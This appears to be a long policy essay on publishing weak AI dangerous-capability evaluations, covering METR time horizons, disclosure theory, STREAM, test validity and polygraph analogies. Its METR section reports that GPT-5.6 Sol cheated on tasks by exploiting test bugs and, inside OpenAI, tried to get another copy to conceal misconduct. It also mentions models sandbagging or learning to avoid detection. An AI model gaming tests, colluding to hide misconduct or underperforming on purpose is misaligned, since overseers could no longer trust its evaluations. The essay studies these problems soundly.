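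Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related argument about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. There is no settled method for measuring this risk, so an auditor has no accepted standard to check a company against. She argues that people cannot develop such standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. This complicates the case for requiring validation before publication, because it is not yet clear what would count as validation. Cotra works at METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models and has an interest in being free to publish, though she wrote in a personal capacity.

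METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

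In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It also removed 15 old tasks and changed 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways for a model to cheat. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR made these corrections itself, so they don't prove that outsiders were needed. But it published the old and new estimates side by side, along with the data, so anyone can see how much an estimate may depend on the choice of tasks. It also disclosed that, of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and estimated them for the other 26. An outsider could hardly have guessed this from the scores.

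Other people have used published data to check whether time horizons carry over to real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on AI performance inside their companies. Naam concluded that the forecasts greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, but Naam could quantify the difference. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released figures of the same detail and quality, so his criticism covers the companies that disclosed the most.

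### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a test flags two-thirds of dangerous models and one-third of harmless ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 10% probability of danger to only 18%. A developer who would add safeguards at a 20% probability could reasonably decide not to add them.

Suppose a company, a government institute and a university each run a test of this quality on the same model, and all three are positive. If the tests are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Initial odds of danger of 1 to 9 then rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If each tester had withheld its result as too weak to act on, nobody would have reached that figure.

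The multiplication fails if the tests share a flaw. Suppose the questions for all three tests have leaked into the training data of one model in five, dangerous or not, and any model trained on them scores highly from memory. Suppose also that each test alone still flags two-thirds of dangerous models and one-third of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, about 219 now set off all three alarms, and about 183 of those are harmless, nearly all flagged because of the leak. The probability that a model is dangerous after three alarms is therefore 16%, lower than after one alarm, because agreement between the tests is now a sign of leaked questions.

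Readers who see only three scores can't tell whether 47% or 16% is the right figure, but they might be able to if they also knew where the questions came from and when the testers wrote them.

Missing results do similar damage. If a company runs ten independent tests of the same quality and gets five alarms and five passes, the results cancel out and the probability of danger stays at 10%. If the company publishes only the passes, a reader who combines them correctly gets a probability of 0.3%. Weak results are therefore safe to combine only when testers publish them regardless of the outcome.

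### What readers infer from silence

Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why a seller who knows the quality of a product would reveal it voluntarily. They assumed that buyers know the seller has the information, that the seller cannot lie about it and that revealing it costs nothing. The seller with the best product will then reveal its quality to get a higher price. Buyers now expect the silent sellers' products to be worse than average, so the silent seller with the best product gains by revealing its quality too, which lowers expectations of the rest again. In the end, only the seller with the worst product has no reason to reveal its quality, and buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst product.

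On this reasoning, a developer will publish even an alarming result without being forced to, as long as everyone knows the result exists. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered what happens when investors don't know whether a firm has anything to report. They cannot tell silent firms with nothing to report from those hiding bad news, so they value both alike, and a firm with bad enough news does better by keeping quiet.

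Suppose that a company uses the test from the earlier example, which correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, and publishes passes but not alarms. If readers know that the test produced a valid result, they can infer an alarm from the lack of a published result and put the probability of danger at 50%. But suppose that half of all tests produce no valid result, whether or not the model is dangerous. Of 1,000 models, 590 then have no published result, because 500 had invalid tests and 90 set off valid alarms. Only 95 of the 590 are dangerous, so readers should put the probability at 16%. That is too low to justify safeguards when the harm is 5 times their cost, yet the company knows that the probability is 50% for the 90 models that set off alarms.

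A company can thus excuse withholding a result by saying it was not valid, and a policy of withholding low-validity results makes that excuse respectable. The excuse is also easy to believe because so many AI tests do have serious faults. A legal duty to publish would remove the choice to withhold, but a company can weaken the excuse on its own by announcing each test beforehand and stating what would make the result invalid.

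Drug trials show how far selective publication can distort the evidence. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that drug companies had registered with the FDA. The agency had judged the results of every trial, so Turner's team could compare its judgments with what appeared in medical journals.

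| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to favour the drug. According to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the agency's data.

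The questionable trials are the closest match to AI tests of low validity. They included failed trials, in which even an established drug, given to some patients as a positive control, did no better than a placebo, so these trials are weak evidence about the new drug. The honest course would have been to publish all 12 questionable trials as inconclusive, but six were published as positive and six were not published at all. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them, so the study does not prove deliberate concealment, but doctors were misled in either case. The team could measure the distortion only because the FDA held every result. Without a similar register of AI tests, nobody can say how many alarming results are missing.

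In AI, the developer may also control what outside testers publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over outside reviewers' publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By October 2026, Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. If a lowest-tier evaluator publishes nothing, readers face the uncertainty that Dye described, because they can't tell whether its test failed or Anthropic refused permission.

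METR is in the highest tier and has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company with a veto could easily have called that finding too uncertain to publish.

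The same arrangement kept much of the evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers of such a list know that hidden evidence exists but not what conclusion it supports, and METR thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the selective release frustrated critics, some of whom already doubted that METR could act as a check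 on a company whose cooperation it needs.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a measurement that it did not trust, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR ran the model on the tasks it had introduced in January, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

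| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates range from about a day and a half to almost seven weeks of work, at 40 hours a week. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

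METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks that may be beyond it, and produces a figure far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval is so wide because little data constrains the upper end of the curve.

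Taken at face value, the figures still contain some information. Even the lowest interval starts at 5 hours, so the model can probably complete tasks of several hours about half the time. The results are therefore some evidence of modest abilities, but they can't rule out large ones because they don't set a believable upper limit. A reader who saw only the headline figure of 11.3 hours could easily assume the opposite.

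METR instead judged the danger from the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its best competitors in software and research. It therefore doubted that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. This is a reasonable way to combine weak evidence, though the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a favourable conclusion.

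Readers also learned that OpenAI had told METR about incidents during the model's use inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR saw the model reason about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents, because the company might then also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried about a later model that showed far fewer such signs, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR also warned that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate does not depend only on the model.

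METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest, which shows that the score depends more on how the tester treats cheating than on anything else in the measurement. A supporter of withholding could argue that METR should have described the cheating and left out the numbers, much as Apollo reported what it had seen in Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. Readers might then have assumed that a small correction would fix the score.

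OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, which disclosed a limit on its independence that a confidence interval could not express.

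### Which results METR puts on its chart

METR publishes its estimates in a public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its stated policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR has a figure it is confident in. It tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR lacks the staff to test every release. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without an estimate. That month it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are well above that limit, and the third's confidence interval extends past it.

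Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that on 6 October the chart's log still showed no update after 8 May. METR had apparently kept GPT-5.6 Sol off the chart and reported all three figures in a separate post. This was a sensible compromise, because plotting the model would have required METR to choose one figure, and people could have copied the chart without the explanation.

The policy still lets METR decide which figures it can vouch for. METR doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to withhold an alarming estimate, but it depends on developers for access. When a model is missing from the chart, readers usually can't tell whether METR ran out of time or distrusted the result. A one-line reason for each missing model would remove most of that doubt.

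In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

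Longer tasks may let METR measure stronger models, but open-ended tasks add a new source of error because people have to judge the answers and may disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so waiting for full validation may take a long time.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Stating a result's limits can mean anything from adding a footnote to giving a full account of the method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop them. The standard applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though much of it would suit other subjects.

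| Group | What the evaluator discloses | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The harm in question, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question | Whether the test measures the right ability |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the evaluator graded answers, how often graders agreed | Whether the scores are reliable |
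| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards in place, the methods used to bring out its ability | Whether a low score reflects refusals or too little effort |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty | How much of the score could be chance |
| Baseline performance | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none | What a given score means in practice |
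| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, disagreements, the time allowed for review before release | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

In one of the paper's invented examples, an evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. Science students who are new to the subject score 60%, and answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill. The evaluator also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers would not need. Readers can see that the test is better at ruling the danger out than at ruling it in, and they can check that the company didn't move the threshold after seeing the score.

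Other criteria make selective reporting harder. A company can make a model look safer by testing it only with its safeguards on, even though users may later find ways around them. STREAM requires the report to state which safeguards were active. The company can omit details that would help an attacker from the public report without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and that body confirms what it saw.

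However, the standard grades the reporting, not the test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a highly flawed evaluation could comply fully if it gave reviewers enough information to discover the flaws. The checklist does not include a false-positive rate or a likelihood ratio, so readers still can't calculate how much a score should change the odds that a model has the dangerous capability. STREAM improves the reporting of published results, but it applies only to evaluations that appear in a report, so a company could leave out an alarming test and still get full marks for the rest.

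Another objection is that disclosure standards assume expert readers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote theirs to help evaluators write reports and third parties assess them. A minister or a hospital manager is unlikely to know whether the graders agreed often enough or the elicitation was thorough, and a longer list of limits may only make the report harder to read.

Supporters of publication can answer that most patients don't read drug trials either. They depend on doctors and researchers who do, and a few competent critics with access to a full report can warn everyone else. The antidepressant trials suggest that even experts need full disclosure, since doctors who read the journals were still misled when trials went unpublished. But the experts' criticism helps only if it reaches the people who make decisions. A developer can quote a low score to its board or to a minister in one sentence,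 and nobody present may know why that score proves so little.

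## The case for restricting uses of a result instead of access to it

A rule could stop a developer from citing a low score to a minister as proof of safety, while still letting everyone see the score. People who favour such restrictions agree that outsiders need to see results and that some decisions should not rest on them. They object to judging a test as good or bad overall, because the same result can be strong evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another.

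### Validity belongs to a use

Educational psychologists have long taken this view of exams and aptitude tests. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives to a score and the action they base on it, not of the test itself. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) adds that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or weaken it.

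The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American professional bodies have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). The Standards define validity in terms of an interpretation of scores for a proposed use (quoted in Shepard 2016, *Evaluating test validity*), and they call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Under the Standards, a test's developer should supply evidence for each use it recommends and warn against specific misuses that past experience makes likely. Anyone who wants to use the scores for something else must justify that use themselves.

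Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise holds that what people validate is a proposed interpretation or use. In practice this means writing out each inference between the score and the decision and looking for evidence of each. For example, a developer that leaves safeguards off because its model solved only 5 of 40 hacking puzzles is assuming that:

- the model would do about as badly on other puzzles of this kind;
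- skill at the puzzles goes with skill at real attacks;
- nobody could get much more out of the model with better tools or more effort;
- an attacker with this much help could not do serious damage.

Adding another 400 puzzles would help only with the first assumption.

Messick also describes two ways a score can reflect something other than the ability being tested. A science exam written in difficult prose is too hard for poor readers who know the science, and a reading test is too easy for pupils who already know the passage. In AI tests, poor elicitation makes a task harder than it should be, while leaked questions and accidental hints make it easier. When a task is harder than it should be, a failure is difficult to interpret, but a model that succeeds anyway has shown at least as much ability as the tester asked for. When a task is too easy, a success may mean little, but a failure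 is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek retells an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line stood so close to the workers that the men, whose arms were longer on average, had too little room to move quickly. The results correctly showed that women packed faster at that line. An employer could have used the results to staff that line, but not to choose packers for a factory with more space.

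Unlike Messick, Cizek thinks that what a score means and whether anyone should use it are separate questions, and that no single judgement of "validity" can answer both. For example, strong evidence that an exam covers the biology curriculum does not settle whether it should decide who gets a diploma, and evidence that the exam keeps pupils in school does not show what it measures. In his view, a score should not be used for anything if its meaning is unsupported, and even if its meaning is well supported, it may still be unsuitable for a particular decision because of the consequences. A regulator can ban a use on either ground, but it should say which, because a validation study can resolve only the objection about meaning.

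*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies the psychologists' approach to AI. It quotes a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably also answer textbook questions on linear algebra. Concluding that the system reasons as well as a human expert is a much larger inference, and larger inferences need more evidence.

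Under the scheme proposed by Salaudeen and colleagues, a developer that claims only that its model answers virology questions well has to show that its quiz covers the field and that the result holds for other questions and formats. If it claims that the model would help a novice in the laboratory, it needs data showing that quiz scores predict how novices perform there. A claim that the model has "expert-level virology skill" is harder still to support, because nobody can observe such a skill directly. The developer would need a theory of what the skill consists of and how it relates to other abilities, and evidence that the quiz measures it and not, say, memory. Salaudeen and colleagues think that AI research lacks such theories. They also argue that a test which fails to measure its intended target may still support narrower claims.

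A restriction can also cover how people combine scores. *FUSE* measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of answers in different units, and compares models on each separately because a total would be meaningless. A reader could use its results to say which of two models scores higher on hazardous knowledge, but not add the scores together to rank models by danger.

### Tests that are informative in one direction

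For dangerous-capability tests, the most useful restrictions depend on whether the result is positive or negative. Imagine a hard test in which a model has to break into a realistic network without help. It catches 40% of dangerous models and clears 98% of harmless ones. An easier proxy task asks the model to write a simple program that nearly any attacker would need. It catches 98% of dangerous models but clears only 40% of harmless ones. With a base rate of 10%, 1,000 models would give these results:

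| | Hard test | Easy proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 40 | 98 |
| Harmless models flagged | 18 | 540 |
| **Probability of danger after a positive result** | **69%** | **15%** |
| Dangerous models passed | 60 | 2 |
| Harmless models passed | 882 | 360 |
| **Probability of danger after a negative result** | **6.4%** | **0.6%** |

The hard test is useful for ruling a capability in and the easy proxy for ruling it out, but neither is much good for the other purpose. The next table shows the average loss per model when a developer relies on just one of them for both, adding safeguards after every positive result and leaving them off after every negative one. As before, safeguards prevent the harm completely and count as a loss of 1 unit.

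| | Harm of 5 units | Harm of 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore both tests | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Follow the hard test | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Follow the easy proxy | 0.65 | 0.68 |

When the harm is 5 units, a developer without a test would leave safeguards off and should add them only on strong evidence of danger, which a positive result on the hard test can provide. When the harm is 20 units, the developer would keep safeguards on and should remove them only on strong evidence of safety, which a negative result on the easy proxy can provide. Using the hard test at 20 units, or the easy proxy at 5, is worse than having no test. Withholding both results would avoid those losses but give up the gains. A rule that allows only two uses, adding safeguards after a positive on the hard test and removing them after a negative on the easy proxy, keeps the gains and prevents the losses.

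Using both tests still leaves many cases unresolved. Suppose the tests' errors are independent, and the developer runs the easy proxy first, then gives the hard test to the 638 models the proxy flagged. The hard test flags about 50 of them, of which 78% are dangerous. For the other 588, the two results cancel out and the probability of danger returns to 10%. Together the tests settle about four cases in ten, so a use restriction must also specify what a developer should do when no permitted result applies.

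Once a proxy is saturated, it can rule out danger for very few models. As models improve, harmless ones also learn to write the simple program. If the proxy now flags every dangerous model and 98% of harmless ones, it flags 982 of the 1,000, and a flagged model has a 10.2% chance of being dangerous. The 18 models it doesn't flag are all harmless, so a negative result is still excellent evidence, but it is rare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with METR's time-horizon tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimate of 12 hours but an upper confidence limit of 60.

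Testers can respond by making the proxy harder. More models will then fail it, but a failure will be less reassuring. Nearly every attacker needs to write simple programs, but a harder task is more likely to be one that some attackers could avoid.

### Claims that a model is safe because it failed a test

Some researchers would put much broader limits on using test results as reassurance that a model is safe. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most. A model that fails a task might succeed with further training, better tools or a method nobody has tried, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything it can do.

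Their best example is a cybersecurity test called CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The original 5% was far below the model's limit.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, the assumptions are that the testers considered every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Predicting what future models can do requires at least seven more assumptions, including that lesser abilities will appear early enough to give warning. If a developer can't justify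 its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think it should still run the tests but not use the results to argue that the model is safe.

They also suggest that regulators could forbid further development when the justifications are inadequate. Because they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, this would halt much of the work on advanced models. A regulator could instead adopt only the ban on safety claims and require safeguards in the meantime.

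Whether the ban should have exceptions depends partly on the kind of danger. To assess misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers could, rather than find its absolute limit. They may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such tests could work in principle, especially against amateurs. The advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that define it, or if someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart see much less hope for tests of whether a model could cause harm on its own initiative, because the model might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the test.

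Kaur provides a reason not to dismiss reassuring results altogether. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate *p* or at a lower rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. If no harmful answer appears, the number of independent prompts needed to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of *k* is approximately:

n ≈ ln(k) / [p × (1 − r)]

If a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, a tester needs about 460 prompts with no harmful answers to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. A clean run on a common benchmark of 520 prompts does slightly better, lowering a 10% probability of the higher rate to 0.8%. Kaur points out that this is 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer would provide. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a tester would expect about five harmful answers in 520 at the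 higher rate, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate.

Rarer harms require more prompts. If the higher rate is one in 100,000, the same tenfold reduction takes about 460,000 prompts, well above the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the practical maximum. Kaur recommends that developers in that position stop enlarging the benchmark, state that clean results cannot certify the model, and rely on other evidence. Nobody has good estimates of these rates for the most catastrophic harms.

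Kaur's calculation concerns how often a model gives harmful answers to prompts like those in the test. Kaur largely agrees with Barnett and Thiergart on the separate question of whether any method of elicitation could produce such answers. When success is rare, a run with no harmful answers provides almost no evidence that a model is incapable, however many prompts the tester uses. A developer might therefore be entitled to say that its model rarely gives harmful answers to such prompts, but not that the model is incapable of giving them.

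Even the modest claim takes more trials than many testers run. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as something to prove: the tester sets an unacceptable success rate, then checks whether the data show that the model's rate is lower. If a model fails every attempt, it takes 299 independent attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. A tester who checks ten capabilities and wants 95% confidence in all ten conclusions together needs about 528 attempts at each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited negative results used too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

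Dangerous behaviour can also be intermittent. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable model tested caused irreversible damage on only one of 20 tasks, and a single audit of that task missed the damage 84% of the time. At that rate, a tester would need 18 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

For experiments with people, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly advises against reporting "no significant difference" as evidence that a model doesn't help people cause harm. Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, recruit enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

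The reason a model fails a test matters, as well as how often it fails. *SoK* (2026), which examines how evaluators certify security products under the international Common Criteria scheme, says that a device that rejects a faulty security certificate passes only if it does so for the right reason, and not because of an unrelated error. Similarly, a developer should have to show that its model failed because it lacked the ability, and not because a tool crashed. *SoK* adds that claims about what a product will not do are harder to stage, judge and document than claims about what it does, yet the product's final certificate gives both the same weight.

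A commenter in the discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* accepts that testers can't give strict guarantees, but thinks they can produce probabilistic limits. A developer could then treat a model as dangerous if the top of a 95% range crossed an agreed threshold. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6 would count as a 60-hour model instead of a 12-hour one. An advantage is that a less precise test leads to more caution, though the range would have to account for uncertainty about elicitation and the choice of tasks, which ordinary confidence intervals leave out.

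These findings justify banning the claim that a model is safe just because it failed a test, but the ban should have exceptions. A developer should be able to use a negative result if it can show that attackers need the tested step, that the test reliably detects the ability in a reference model known to have it, and that its testers were better equipped to elicit the ability than the attackers in question. A developer will seldom be able to show all this for state-backed attackers or for a model that might be hiding its abilities, but it might sometimes be able to for a test of whether a model can help an amateur.

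### The polygraph

American law has restricted the use of one weak test, the polygraph, for decades. A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning, and an examiner judges from the record whether the person is lying. In 2003, a National Academies committee published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, which calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a fairly generous accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

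| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the second, it would investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

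The same test can be much more informative in other settings. Suppose one of five people with access to a safe has stolen from it, and the test performs as it does at the first threshold, failing 80% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent. Someone who fails then has a 56% chance of being the thief. This is too low to justify dismissing anyone, but an investigator could reasonably use it to decide whose alibi to check first.

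The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 makes a similar distinction. It prohibits most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a lie-detector test, and from using or inquiring about the results of one. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if it reasonably suspects that the employee was involved. Companies that handle controlled drugs and some security firms may test applicants. Even in these cases, the employer may not dismiss or reject a person on the test result alone.

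However, the Act also exempts federal, state and local governments. Agencies such as the CIA and the FBI have continued to use polygraphs to screen staff, although the committee's calculation showed that the test performs badly for screening. The exemption therefore has little to do with where the test works best. Legislators who restrict AI tests may face similar pressure to exempt security agencies or favoured companies.

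Defenders of government polygraph screening say that it deters spies and leads some people to confess. The committee accepted that a polygraph could have these effects even if it were inaccurate, as long as people believed it worked. The *Standards* sensibly say that anyone who recommends a test for an indirect benefit should provide separate evidence of that benefit. If a company says that a weak biology test is worth running because it trains staff for a better one, that may be a good reason to run the test, but not to trust its score.

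### Risk scales for suicide

British health guidance restricts the use of a weak test both to justify giving care and to justify withholding it. Clinicians have often used questionnaires to sort people who harm themselves by their risk of suicide. In 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England, told clinicians not to use such scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. NICE also advised against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes.

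A scale can be useless for both decisions. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide, and that a scale rates half of those 50, and a fifth of all the others, as high-risk. The high-risk group would contain 2,015 people, about 99% of whom would survive. A hospital that offered help only to that group would turn away the other 25 people who later died.

NICE told clinicians to base their decisions on each person's needs and how to keep that person safe, which they can assess without a prediction. For AI developers, the equivalent would be to keep safeguards on by default, although that is a greater burden than a conversation with a patient.

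### Enforcing a use restriction

The main objection to restricting uses is that nobody can enforce the restriction once a score is public. A board that has read a low score can't forget it, and a developer that removes safeguards because of it can give another reason. Journalists and investors can draw whatever conclusion they like. Withholding the score at least keeps it from outsiders who would misuse it, though the developer still has it.

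The polygraph law is easier to enforce than a rule on AI tests would be. Employees usually know when an employer has asked them to take a test, and they can sue for reinstatement and lost pay. If a developer drops its safeguards because of a false pass, no identifiable person has a reason to complain until someone misuses the model, and perhaps not even then.

Supporters can reply that the rule only has to control a small number of formal decisions for which a developer or regulator gives written reasons, not what people think. A reviewer can delete the barred result from a safety case and ask whether the remaining evidence still justifies the conclusion. If it doesn't, the safety case fails, whatever the board privately believes. This check is possible only if developers set out their reasoning, and according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, they often don't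 explain how they interpret their results or what would change their minds. The rule would therefore have to require a written argument as well as restrict how the result is used in it.

Publishing the score also helps enforce limits on its use, because critics who can see both the score and the rule can point out violations. This argument is much less convincing for informal influence. A minister who has heard a low score may become less interested in regulation without ever writing down why, and no review of safety cases would detect that.

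A one-directional restriction also affects which tests developers choose to run. If a company can be forced to add safeguards after a high score on a hard test, but can never remove them after a low score, it gains nothing by running the test and may lose a great deal. Without outside pressure, it would run fewer hard tests or put less effort into elicitation. A regulator could make the tests compulsory and have outsiders run them. It could also let developers earn an exception to the restriction by paying for a study of how often the test fails to detect a capability in a reference model that has it, which would give them a reason to improve the test.

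## How informative current dangerous-capability tests are

To earn such an exception, a developer would need a reference model that everyone agrees has the capability, and no such model exists for the most serious dangers. Much of the dispute over restricting results stems from the same gap. People who would withhold results tend to assume that current tests provide almost no information, while people who would publish them assume that the tests provide some, and neither group has measured error rates to support its view. Existing evidence suggests that how informative the tests are differs between biology, hacking and AI research, and between alarming and reassuring results.

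### Why the error rates are mostly unknown

For catastrophic harm, testers have no confirmed cases to check a test against. They can build a model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, but nobody has confirmed that any model can guide an amateur all the way to a working weapon, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm this safely. The same problem affected *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which graded studies of whether people might lose control of AI systems. It left out criterion validity, a standard check that compares a test with an accepted measure of the same thing, because no accepted measure existed for the properties being studied.

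Whether a model is dangerous also depends on who uses it and what they attack. A model that helps a trained virologist may be useless to a novice, and one that could break into most company networks last year may fail once those companies install new software. Testers have to specify the threat before they can classify models as dangerous or harmless, and testers who specify different threats may classify the same model differently.

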